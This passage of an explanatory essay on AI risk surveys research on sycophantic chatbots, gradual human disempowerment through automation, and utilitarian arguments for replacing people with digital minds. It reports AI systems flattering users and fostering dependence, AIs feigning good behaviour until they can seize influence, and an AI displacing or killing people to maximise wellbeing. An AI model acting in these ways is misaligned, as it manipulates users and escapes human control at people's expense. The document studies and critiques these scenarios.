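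Randomised trials are better evidence of chatbots' effects. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to vary how strongly it tried to form a relationship with the user. In the first session, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Users of the friendlier versions still felt sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. Their emotional and social health was no better than that of people using the colder versions.

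About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependence. The AI's friendliness explained only a small part of this. For every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern. Among those who also discussed their emotions with it, there was one more for every 11.

Flattery can affect people after a single conversation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a more balanced AI. Those who talked to the flattering AI felt more certain that they had been right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher and were more inclined to use it again. Cheng and colleagues (2026)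 later published a version in *Science* that draws on three experiments with 2,405 people.

Researchers are beginning to run longer trials on how talking to an AI affects people's other relationships. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a trial in which 1,400 American adults had a flattering, challenging or neutral AI to talk to over 12 sessions, or no AI. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found in a five-day trial with 992 people that their sense of closeness to an AI depended more on repeated use than on whether the AI had information about them.

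People don't always do what a chatbot suggests. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with an AI or another person, or had no discussion. Participants judged the AI more rational, trustworthy and sycophantic than the human advisers, but donated about the same in all three conditions.

These findings show that people can like and trust a system that isn't good for them, so their approval would be a poor safeguard against a superintelligence that managed their lives badly. But they don't establish that a superintelligence would do this. Most of the measured effects are small, and nobody has followed users for decades. A superintelligence might also understand its users well enough to notice when they were becoming dependent, and help them if it cared. But chatbot users can stop using the chatbot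 and ask a friend, while people in a preserve might have nobody else to ask.

### Could life under a guardian be better than life now?

Many people would gain a great deal from a capable guardian. By United Nations estimates, about 4.8 million children died before the age of five in 2023, and malaria killed nearly 600,000 people. A mother who has lost a child to malaria might reasonably think that giving up parachuting would be a small sacrifice. People who are hungry or sick also have less freedom than those of us who worry about guardians tend to assume. An AI that fed and cured them would give them more power to build good lives, even if it took away some of their choices.

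We already accept protections such as speed limits and building codes, which restrict people without ruining their lives, and few of us ever use our share of influence over the course of civilisation. People who had grown up safe under a kind guardian might find our world appalling and refuse to swap. Some of them would be showing the same attachment to the familiar as De Brigard's students, but we might be too when we prefer our own world.

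This is a good argument that a guardian could improve on the present, at least if it were much less strict than the humanoids. It is a weaker argument for accepting confinement, because an AI that can cure malaria could presumably do it without banning violins or deciding how many children people have. We should compare life under a strict guardian with the alternatives the same AI could offer, as well as with life today.

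It would also matter whether people could change their minds. Someone who accepts a guardian to save her children might want more freedom once they grow up. Bales suggests AI systems that cared about human flourishing might build institutions to limit what any AI could do to people. Such institutions could let a town vote to allow motorcycles, or to send its guardian away. The humanoids would never have agreed to that, because people would have been less safe without them.

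## Could many AIs displace people without a takeover?

A town's vote to send its guardian away works only if something can make the guardian go. Voters today can press a government that ignores them by striking, withholding taxes or refusing to fight, and no government can manage without them for long. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose this hold over governments, companies and culture even if no AI ever seized power or disobeyed its owner.

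### Why institutions look after people

Kulveit and colleagues ask what keeps economies and states serving people fairly well. Part of the answer is deliberate action, such as voting, striking and boycotting, but they think a less visible cause matters more. Economies and states can't run without human work and thought, so whoever runs them has to keep people alive, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

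A commuter can buy coffee every morning because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas earn their living by getting it to her. She can pay for it because she does useful work too. In the United States, wages make up about 60% of national income and consumer spending about 70%, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. If AI did most of the work, most of the money would go to whoever owned the AI, and sellers would cater to those owners.

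States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that wanted a skilled workforce and a motivated army had a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey him, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Automated police would not have that reason to refuse.

Culture has similarly depended on people to pass on songs, customs and ideologies. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and read most of what circulates, an idea could spread widely without benefiting people. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these posts and articles ended up in the training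 data of later models. Some models from other companies would then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

This could happen without anyone intending it. A company that has people check every decision may lose customers to a faster rival that doesn't, and a country with an all-human army may fear one that uses AI. Expectations can also add to the pressure. A student who expects AI to do all the translating soon won't train as a translator, which leaves employers with fewer translators and more reason to use AI.

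A healthy institution may correct a failing one, as governments do when they regulate markets, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can just as easily work against people. The tobacco industry, for example, used its profits for decades to shape both laws and public attitudes. Correcting one institution's failure can also leave people vulnerable to another. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job to AI, they come to depend on it for income while it stops depending on them.

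### Following the money

Suppose a country taxes wages at 35% and profits at 25%. AI then triples its national income but halves its total wages.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Profits | 40 | 270 |
| Tax from wages | 21 | 10.5 |
| Tax from profits | 10 | 67.5 |
| Share of tax that comes from wages | 68% | 13% |

The government now has two and a half times as much revenue, so everyone could be better off. It could give 40 of its 78 units to the public, leaving people with about 50% more than they used to take home, and still have more to spend on everything else than before.

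But a general strike would once have cost the government two thirds of its tax revenue directly, and more as factories shut down, whereas now it would cost about an eighth. The firms that own the AI pay nearly all the rest, and a finance minister may worry more about one of them moving abroad than about a large protest. The firms can also spend some of their 202.5 units of after-tax profit on lobbying and advertising, perhaps to persuade voters that the payments are too generous. People can still vote, but they have less leverage if a government decides to ignore the result.

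Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people stay rich but lose influence. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures remain marginal in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because automated firms use the land that feeds them for something more profitable, as in the earlier example of comparative advantage.

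Even relative disempowerment could be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. It also points out that dependence need not lead to disempowerment. For example, we depend completely on the engineers who run our power stations, but they don't rule us.

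### States that live on oil

Some governments get most of their revenue from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens. Political scientists call them rentier states, and Saudi Arabia is a standard example. A government with enough oil has less need to bargain with taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of army officers and leading families. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by AI profits to become less responsive to its citizens for the same reasons.

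Researchers disagree about how strong this effect is. In 2001, Michael Ross reported that among 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, those more dependent on oil tended to be less democratic. But in 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that rising oil income did not generally make a country less democratic. The pattern Ross found may exist because badly governed countries produce little else and so end up dependent on oil. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies and kept far more of the profit. If they are right, the political danger comes from the money a government collects rather than from the resource itself.

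Norway was already a stable democracy when it found its large oil fields in 1969, and it still is one. That suggests good institutions can survive a change in where a government's money comes from, at least if they are in place first.

The comparison with oil states is too pessimistic about living standards. Gulf governments share a good deal of their oil money with their citizens, partly to keep the peace, and many of those citizens live very comfortably. In other ways the comparison may be too optimistic. Oil states show what can happen when a government depends less on its taxpayers, but even the richest of them needs people to guard its palaces and run its ministries. It also needs customers abroad, most of whom pay for petrol out of their wages. A state with advanced enough AI might need neither human guards nor human customers.

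### Earlier versions of the argument

Bostrom described where such a process might end in his essay "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He imagined a world of competing minds, some uploaded to computers, in which those that spent time on play, art or friendship lost out to those that only worked. Minds might also hand over more and more of their thinking to more efficient specialised modules, until no conscious mind remained. The result would be a rich and technologically advanced society with nobody in it whose welfare mattered. Bostrom thought that preventing this might require a "singleton", a single authority powerful enough to control competition everywhere. The drawback is that people would then have only one power to rely on.

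Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, explains how people might lose control while every report they receive is good. Trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure over short periods. An AI can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by testing different messages, but it can't use such tests to learn whether a vote for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. In this scenario, as AI systems improve, companies and governments get much better at hitting measurable targets, but the targets increasingly differ from what people cared about. Police forces reduce complaints by making it harder to complain. Investors still own their shares and think they are changing the world, but their AI advisers have only learned to make them feel that way. People fix some of the problems they notice, until the fixes become too complicated for anyone to design without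 AI.

Christiano also describes a more violent ending. Some AI systems might seek influence for its own sake and behave well until a war or a large cyberattack leaves people too weak to recover control.

Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the taxonomy of omnicidal futures, told a story in 2021 about companies that no longer need people. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, businesses that don't buy software to do their managers' jobs fall behind those that do. Mostly automated companies in mining, construction, property and power form what Critch calls a production web, trading with one another until together they can make everything they need. The last human workers leave with generous retirement packages. Goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that the companies are doing any harm, and even their own board members can't tell whether the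 companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them, and farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen run out.

Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves instead of being bypassed. Both versions end as the original does, which is his main addition to the argument. If competition is strong enough, who automates first may not matter much.

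In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks considers how competition shapes AIs themselves. Natural selection requires only that traits vary, that they can be passed on, and that some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet these conditions because developers make many versions and base new ones on those that succeed. If 1% of AI assistants tend to make their customers dependent on them, and their numbers grow by 20% per generation relative to the rest, they will outnumber the others after about 25 generations and make up about 99% of all assistants after 50. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "selfish" for any trait that expands AIs' influence at people's expense, whatever the AI intends. By this definition, an AI is selfish if it helps engineers design a successor that is more capable but harder to understand.

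People do most of the selecting among AIs at present, so the process is more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild, and dog breeders have mostly produced animals that are good to people. But harmful traits in an AI can be harder to notice than biting in a dog, and buyers can select only for what they notice. The ratings that made GPT-4o flatter its users show how a pleasant trait can spread even though it isn't good for them.

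### A goal that no machine has

Each AI in the production web may do exactly what its owner asks. One negotiates the price of steel, another plans delivery routes, and a third decides which warehouse to close. None of them aims to displace people.

Critch compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others walk on and she hurries to catch up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still gets there. Competition can keep automation on course in a similar way. If a company insists on keeping its human managers, faster rivals take its customers, and the managers lose their jobs anyway. We could then predict that automation will continue without knowing which companies will carry it out.

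An economy like this behaves as if its final goal were to produce more, with human welfare left out, just as friendship was missing from the proxy in the town with twelve units. The likeness is limited, though, and Critch himself warns against treating such processes as agents. A superintelligence that wanted to maximise production would foresee a law limiting production and try to block it. Competition involves no such planning, and some companies might even support the law because it would hurt their rivals more. This should make an economy easier to redirect than a hostile superintelligence. But there is no single machine to switch off, and retraining one company's AI would only let another company take its place.

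If Christiano and Hendrycks are right, goals also matter in another way. Competition may begin among AIs with no ambitions of their own and gradually favour those that want influence, so that the problem comes from the AIs' goals as well as from the economy.

### Would people still own the machines?

An optimist can accept this argument about wages and still expect people to stay in charge, because people own the machines. If AI makes capital enormously productive, the people who own that capital will be very rich and can spend their money on things humans value.

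The most immediate problem is that many people own very little. The poorer half of American households owns only about 1% of the country's shares. If a few thousand shareholders kept control, almost everyone else would lose their influence, even though humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense.

Even people who own a lot of capital could fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that capital doesn't preserve power when technology changes quickly. English landowners began the industrial revolution with most of the country's wealth and influence, and lost their lead to factory owners. Something similar could happen to anyone who spends their profits. Suppose capital earns 20% a year. A family that spends half its profits grows its capital by 10% a year, while an automated company that reinvests everything grows its capital by 20%. If they start with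 the same amount, after 20 years the family has nearly seven times what it started with, but the company has almost six times as much as the family.

But the landowners mostly stayed rich, and so does this family. The family is in danger only if the company eventually outbids it for something essential or uses its wealth to take the family's property. The company presumably has owners too, and if its AI does what they want, they can tell it to start paying them at any time.

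Critics of the production web have pressed this last point. A company whose AI is fully aligned with its shareholders could automate as completely and trade as quickly as any other, so the AI's loyalty wouldn't put it at a competitive disadvantage. It isn't clear, then, when the company's resources would start to flow somewhere its shareholders didn't want, unless the AI was misaligned. Christiano presents his own scenarios as what happens if developers fail at intent alignment, which means getting an AI to try to do what its operators want.

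Kulveit and colleagues reply that loyal AIs are not enough, because the drift can continue while every system follows its instructions. Their best examples involve people with conflicting interests. Each country's leaders might prefer that nobody automate their army, but still automate their own because they expect others to. A loyal AI would help them do it. Each owner might likewise want a livable planet but prefer that someone else pay for it. These are collective action problems, which people often failed to solve before AI existed.

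However, a loyal AI could also help its owners negotiate, check whether others are keeping their promises, and foresee where competition is leading. People who saw that they were heading for starvation would have overwhelming reason to make a deal. Extinction therefore seems unlikely if the AIs really are loyal and honest, though a large loss of influence for ordinary people still seems quite possible.

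An AI that serves people loyally in a single task may also fail to give them what they want overall. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people will compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with independent AIs. If these teams win business because they are efficient, but let the AI's judgements replace those of their human members, important work could gradually stop reflecting human values even though people were still doing it.

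### Could voters and governments stop it?

Pensioners are a counterexample to the claim that governments look after only those they need. Most pensioners do no paid work and would make poor soldiers, yet politicians in many democracies compete hard for their support. They vote in large numbers, and laws that are hard to repeal protect their pensions. A whole population living on AI profits might do just as well.

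But pensioners live among workers who love them, expect to grow old themselves, and could strike if a government stopped paying pensions. We don't know whether votes would be enough if nobody could strike, because no democracy has ever been in that position.

Governments have also restrained competition before, by banning child labour and limiting working hours, although employers complained that foreign rivals would ruin them. Workers won many of those laws when factories could not run without their labour, which suggests that rules for AI will be easier to pass before people lose their economic importance. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI by the token (the small unit of text that language models process), gives this reason for acting early.

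A tax on AI could replace lost wages, but it could also make the political problem worse. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models a tax on AI that pays everyone an equal basic income. The more such a tax raises, the more the state resembles one funded by oil. Alaska is a somewhat reassuring example, since it has no state income tax and has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Voters defend the dividend fiercely, but the governor still cut it by about half in 2016.

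Governments also need to be able to tax the income from AI. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* warns that if countries don't cooperate, multinational companies will probably shift their profits to tax havens. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) considers a country like the United Kingdom that buys most of its AI from abroad, so income that used to go to British workers goes to foreign owners. A tax on local profits would miss much of that income. A charge on each use of AI might capture it, because the customers are in Britain, but a provider with few competitors could pass the charge on to them. Americans who have proposed levies include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who suggested 3% of the revenue from using AI models, and Gabriel Weinberg of DuckDuckGo, who proposed a 10% surcharge to help displaced workers. The US government can tax most of the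 AI firms, so the same tax could work well there and badly in Britain.

Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that limit AI to delay the problem rather than solve it, because the more profit a rule prevents, the more companies gain by evading it. In one of Critch's scenarios, countries with loose rules boom until countries with strict rules relax them. This pressure would be a serious problem for a country acting alone, but less so for a group of countries that together controlled the chip factories and most of the customers.

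In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues on sociological grounds that gradual scenarios leave out people's reactions. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops, but according to Jedlička they all make matters worse. People in these scenarios slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, which he thinks is unlikely because people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless may organise, protest or vote for bans long before it happens. Jedlička calls a sudden social break of this kind a "social singularity".

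The criticism is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would go smoothly. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance and suggest that AI surveillance could help governments break it up, but that would come fairly late. Jedlička shows less about where the resistance would lead. A popular movement might win sensible laws, but it might also cause a violent conflict or frighten governments into automating their police sooner.

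### Early signs in the labour market

If the argument is right, the economic part of the process should eventually show up in data on jobs and pay. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for it in payroll records for millions of American workers up to mid-2025. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Among older workers in the same occupations, employment had held steady or grown. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, and was largely absent where they use it to help them work.

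We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing beginners, who know mostly what is in textbooks, before experienced workers. It would also fit Kulveit and colleagues' worry about expectations, since a firm that hires no beginners will have few experienced workers in ten years. But the study didn't assign AI to some firms at random. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firms to allow for shocks like these, but a firm short of money may also cut its hiring of beginners first.

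Other evidence from the same period shows much less change. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records. They found that by the end of 2024, using chatbots had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours, and they could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was not changing much faster than it had after the arrival of computers or the internet. These findings are compatible with the American payroll data, because a fall in hiring among one small age group may barely change an average. All of these studies predate the more capable AI agents of 2026.

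Wages may give little warning that AI is about to displace workers. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model, based on work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise early in automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. Suppose AI takes over everything in a hospital except nursing. The hospital can treat many more patients, so it needs more nurses and pays them more. If robots then learn to nurse, the hospital won't pay a person more than a robot costs. Wages can therefore rise whether people will remain essential or are about to be replaced.

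The share of national income that goes to workers is more relevant to the argument, but a further fall would not necessarily be due to AI. By some official measures, the US share had already fallen by several percentage points after 2000, long before chatbots were widely used. None of these figures measures influence directly, either. A bank could keep its entire staff and still let an AI decide who gets a mortgage, and its payroll records would show no change. Kulveit and colleagues would like to know what fraction of large companies' major decisions AI systems make, and how much money AIs spend without supervision.

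## Could an AI with defensible values still displace people?

An AI could also displace people for reasons that many moral philosophers take seriously. Suppose its final goal is to maximize the total wellbeing in the world, whoever enjoys it. It would value people's wellbeing, and would cure their diseases if it had no better use for the resources. But it might find that other minds can produce more wellbeing than people do from the same resources.

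### Five hundred minds for one person

Someone with an affluent way of life uses about 10,000 watts, counting her heating, her travel, her food and the goods she buys. Her brain runs on about 20 watts. If engineers could run a digital mind on as little power as a brain, the power that supports her could support

10,000 ÷ 20 = 500

of them. If each was as happy as she is, giving them her power would produce five hundred times as much wellbeing. The average person alive today uses about 2,500 watts, which would support 125 minds. The AI could try to keep people more cheaply, but even the 100 watts that a human body runs on would support five digital minds.

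This calculation makes several assumptions. The hardware would have to be very efficient, since a single advanced AI chip now draws hundreds of watts. The digital minds would have to be conscious, or have some other property that makes their lives matter morally. Each would have to be about as happy as a person, and its happiness would have to count as much. Creating a happy new mind would also have to be as good as giving the same amount of happiness to someone who already exists. Total utilitarians accept this last assumption, but many other philosophers don't.

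### Digital minds with stronger claims

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that low running costs are only one of nine ways digital minds could get more wellbeing out of resources than we do. They call a being that is superhumanly good at this a super-beneficiary. The idea goes back to Nozick's "utility monster", which gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require everyone to sacrifice themselves to it.

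A digital mind on fast hardware might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. It might also feel greater pleasure than we can. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end any chance of having children, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Engineers could design minds without that imbalance.

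Rejecting hedonism doesn't avoid the problem, because other theories of wellbeing lead to similar results. On a desire theory, a mind whose only desire was that at least fourteen stars exist would take very few resources to satisfy. On an objective list theory, digital minds might have more and deeper friendships than humans can maintain, or pursue projects too elaborate for any human.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes the paper it responds to for not distinguishing a single mind that benefits more than any human could from many minds that outweigh us by their numbers. The distinction matters to people who doubt that we can add up benefits to different individuals. They may think, for example, that we shouldn't let one man die to spare a million others a headache. But their view gives humans less protection against the claims of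 five hundred digital minds, because each has a whole life at stake.

Ordinary principles of fairness could lead to the same problem, even for people who aren't utilitarians. For example, a country might spend a trillion dollars a year on a basic income, which gives each of its 100 million people $10,000. A million digital minds then gain the same right, and their number doubles every month. After seven months they outnumber the people and, if they can vote, control the budget. After ten months, an equal payment has shrunk to about $890 a year, which is too little to feed a person, though it might keep a digital mind running.

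The country could avoid this by favouring humans or by limiting how fast digital minds multiply. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether we would accept similar limits on ourselves. If a machine could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, governments would probably restrict its use, perhaps by making parents set aside enough money for each child's needs. If people could copy themselves, the law might make them share one vote with their copies. Rules like these wouldn't discriminate against digital minds, because they would apply to anyone who could reproduce that quickly.

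### Worthy successors

Some people think it would not be a catastrophe if machines replaced us altogether. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future robots our "mind children" in his 1988 book of the same name, and later argued that we should give them every advantage and retire when we had nothing left to contribute. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that AI will inevitably succeed humanity and that we should prepare for this without fear.

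Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* describes an invitation-only symposium on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said there that AI should be a tool for human flourishing, the organiser, Dan Faggella, called him brave for entering the room.

Defenders of succession don't have to be utilitarians. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Fin Moorhouse contrasts the "humanity forever" view, on which a great future must remain recognisably human, with the view that it must be radically different from humanity today. Both sides want to avoid obvious disasters but could disagree profoundly about what should come afterwards. Thorstad mentions a related argument that a future without humanity would not be catastrophic, because our replacements might be wiser and more numerous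 than we are.

The comparison between AI successors and children has some merit. Everyone alive in 1850 has died, and few people think it was a catastrophe that others took their place. But those people mostly chose to have children and handed over control gradually, and their descendants still care about much of what they cared about. An AI that killed its makers and used their land for something they would have hated would be stealing the land rather than inheriting it as children do.

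*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that successionism draws on ideas that make our replacement seem less tragic, such as the idea that humans are cruel and irrational apes. This may help explain the view's appeal, but it doesn't show that it is false.

*Alignment and succession*, an online discussion, describes a dilemma for critics of succession. If they say what makes a future valuable, they must admit that something other than humans might provide more of it. If they refuse to say, and hold that everyone should pursue their own desires, they can't object when an AI does the same.

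The first half of this dilemma has a good reply. A father who values his daughter's kindness and wit wouldn't swap her for a kinder and wittier girl, because he loves her and not just her good qualities. People can value humanity in the same way. But it's harder to love people who don't exist yet, so this reply works better against killing living people than against a future in which nobody has any more children.

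### Loyalty, rights and doubt

Bernard Williams defended loyalty to our own species in "The Human Prejudice", an essay in a 2006 collection. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who come to Earth, study us fairly, and conclude that the world would be better without us. Williams thought a human could reasonably ask anyone who supported the aliens, "Which side are you on?" He thought we don't have to show that humans matter most from the point of view of the universe, because there is no such point of view.

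Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have often used loyalty to their own group to justify oppression. If we favour humans because they belong to our community, digital minds that worked as our assistants and administrators might belong to it too, perhaps more than strangers in distant countries do. Loyalty also has limits. A mother may spend her money on her own child before helping others, but she shouldn't steal another child's medicine.

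Williams's argument gives humans a good reason not to build an AI that would replace us. Its greater weakness is that it gives the AI no reason to spare us, since the AI isn't human and could answer Williams's question by saying that it was on everyone's side.

An appeal to rights could persuade an AI even though it isn't human. Many moral theories forbid killing an innocent person even when her death would do more good overall. For example, a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor to save five patients with her organs. An AI that accepted this rule couldn't kill our affluent woman to power five hundred other minds. But a right not to be killed wouldn't guarantee her 10,000 watts, and as in the basic income example, an AI might not have to violate anyone's rights to leave people very poor.

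Another way to protect people is to hold, as the philosopher Jan Narveson did, that morality is about making people happy and gives us no reason to create new happy beings. An AI that agreed with him would have no duty to create digital minds, and might have a duty not to if those minds would harm existing people. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version of this view would also give us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. And once digital minds exist, even someone who holds this view has to count their happiness too.

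A simpler answer seems to be that our successors might not be conscious, and replacing us with beings that feel nothing might destroy all the wellbeing on Earth. *Digital Minds* notes that the designs companies find profitable might not be conscious, although some influential researchers have been building features associated with consciousness into AI systems to make them more capable.

But an AI that maximised expected wellbeing could act in spite of such doubts. Suppose it thinks that digital minds are either exactly as happy as people or feel nothing. Five hundred of them are then a better bet than one person as long as the chance that they are conscious is above

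1 ÷ 500 = 0.2%.

The AI could be 99% sure that the minds felt nothing and still replace us. The possibility that their lives would be bad is a stronger reason for it to hold back. If the minds were as likely to be miserable as happy, and to the same degree, creating them would have an expected value of zero. The AI would also have good reason to wait if it could learn more about consciousness, since it could build the minds later but might not be able to bring people back.

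### Sharing the universe

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. A total utilitarian should think this about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Most humans might think it over 90% as good as humans getting everything, because advanced AI would make even a tiny share worth far more than everything we own today.

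If the whole reachable universe were divided up, even a small human share would be enormous. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that we could affect 20 billion galaxies, so a 0.01% share would be two million galaxies. If each has a hundred billion stars, that is 25 million stars for every person now alive.

The offer looks much worse if the AI hasn't yet left Earth. A 0.01% share of the sunlight Earth absorbs is about 1.2 × 10¹³ watts, or 1,500 watts per person, well below the 2,500 watts the average person uses now. People would therefore need a guaranteed minimum at first, and the percentage share could replace it once there was more energy to divide.

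A strict utilitarian AI would also be reluctant to keep an agreement to split resources with humans. The Sun's output could run about 2 × 10²⁵ minds at 20 watts each, and the AI would count each one it didn't create as a loss. The agreement is attractive while neither side knows which will end up in control, but the side that gains control could benefit from breaking it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest making sure that a large majority of digital minds want to uphold the agreement and design their successors to want the same.

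It may be wrong to design minds to consent to our privileges. We would object if parents genetically engineered their children to be obedient. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, and might be able to do so without causing the inner conflict an engineered child could suffer. Both points are reasonable, but they don't make every choice of preferences acceptable. A teacher also has to teach her pupils something, and we would still object if she taught them to serve her.

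An AI that was uncertain about morality might keep the bargain without such engineering. Even if it thought creating super-beneficiaries was probably the best use of resources, it could set some aside for people in case it was wrong. Many of us support expensive minorities for a mixture of reasons. Shulman and Bostrom's examples include the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

William MacAskill's *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026) proposes a theory of value that might give an impartial AI another reason to keep people. On nearly all existing theories, he argues, the best use of a fixed stock of resources is to keep copying whichever mind is most efficient. Raising every life in a world of varied, excellent lives to the level of the best one would make that world better. If only levels of wellbeing count, the improved world is exactly as good as a world of identical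 copies of the best life, so the copies must be better than the original varied lives.

MacAskill finds this conclusion hard to accept, since most of us wouldn't choose to relive one perfect experience for ever, even if we could never get bored. On his alternative, the Saturation View, very similar experiences add less and less value as they multiply. Some human lives might then add more value than another batch of copies. But the theory wouldn't protect any particular people, because an AI could create human-like experiences on a computer. The AI would also have less reason to add human lives once many similar ones existed.

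### How a future can go well and lose most of its value

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the future would probably fall far short of its potential even if people and digital minds shared the universe peacefully. They score futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future, defined as one better than 99.99% of the ways things might go, is 1. They call a future "mostly great" if it scores at least one half and a "eutopia" if it scores at least 0.9. If a future scores below one half, a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than having that future for certain.

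Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this is a strange thing to believe about a world in which everyone is free and happy. But they point out that most people since the invention of farming have lived amid moral catastrophes such as slavery, often without recognising them, and we may be doing the same. Tens of billions of farmed animals live miserable lives every year, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries.

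Future mistakes could be just as hard to see as past ones. If people own digital minds as they own software, those minds might have much worse lives than they could have had. If digital minds get full voting rights, they might soon outvote everyone else, and the future they controlled would lose almost all its value if human values are distinctively important. A society that acted on the wrong theory of wellbeing could also waste most of its resources. It might create blissful machines with no friends when friendship matters, or support rich human lives with less pleasure when only pleasure matters.

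If value is a product of factors, as in their formula with five factors, one such mistake is enough to spoil the whole. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth has an average of 0.74, but its value is only

0.9⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 0.07.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. If value grows in proportion to the resources used well, a wonderful society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value. If value has an upper limit, a single happy solar system might achieve most of it. But on one natural version of this view, bad things have a similar limit and are counted separately, so one solar system's worth of misery anywhere in the universe would stop the future from being mostly great.

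The five-factor model's result depends heavily on its assumption that the factors are independent. If they are, the chance of a mostly great future is about one in 1,300. If they always rise and fall together, perhaps because a society that reflects well gets everything right, the chance is about 13%. The truth is probably in between, since wise institutions would help with many problems but wouldn't solve all of them.

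*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, such as one in which humanity spreads suffering wildlife across the galaxies. This omission is serious because giving humanity more power and space in such a future would make things worse. Allowing negative factors in the model wouldn't fix the problem, because two of them would multiply to give a positive value.

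Another objection is that Moorhouse and MacAskill pursue the wrong goal. They compare reaching a eutopia to sailing to a small island. A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* replies that if we will probably miss the island, we should improve the ship and look for good waters nearby. Moorhouse concedes that scoring futures against the best possible one can make them sound barren when they aren't, since even a world that scored 0.00001 might be far better than ours.

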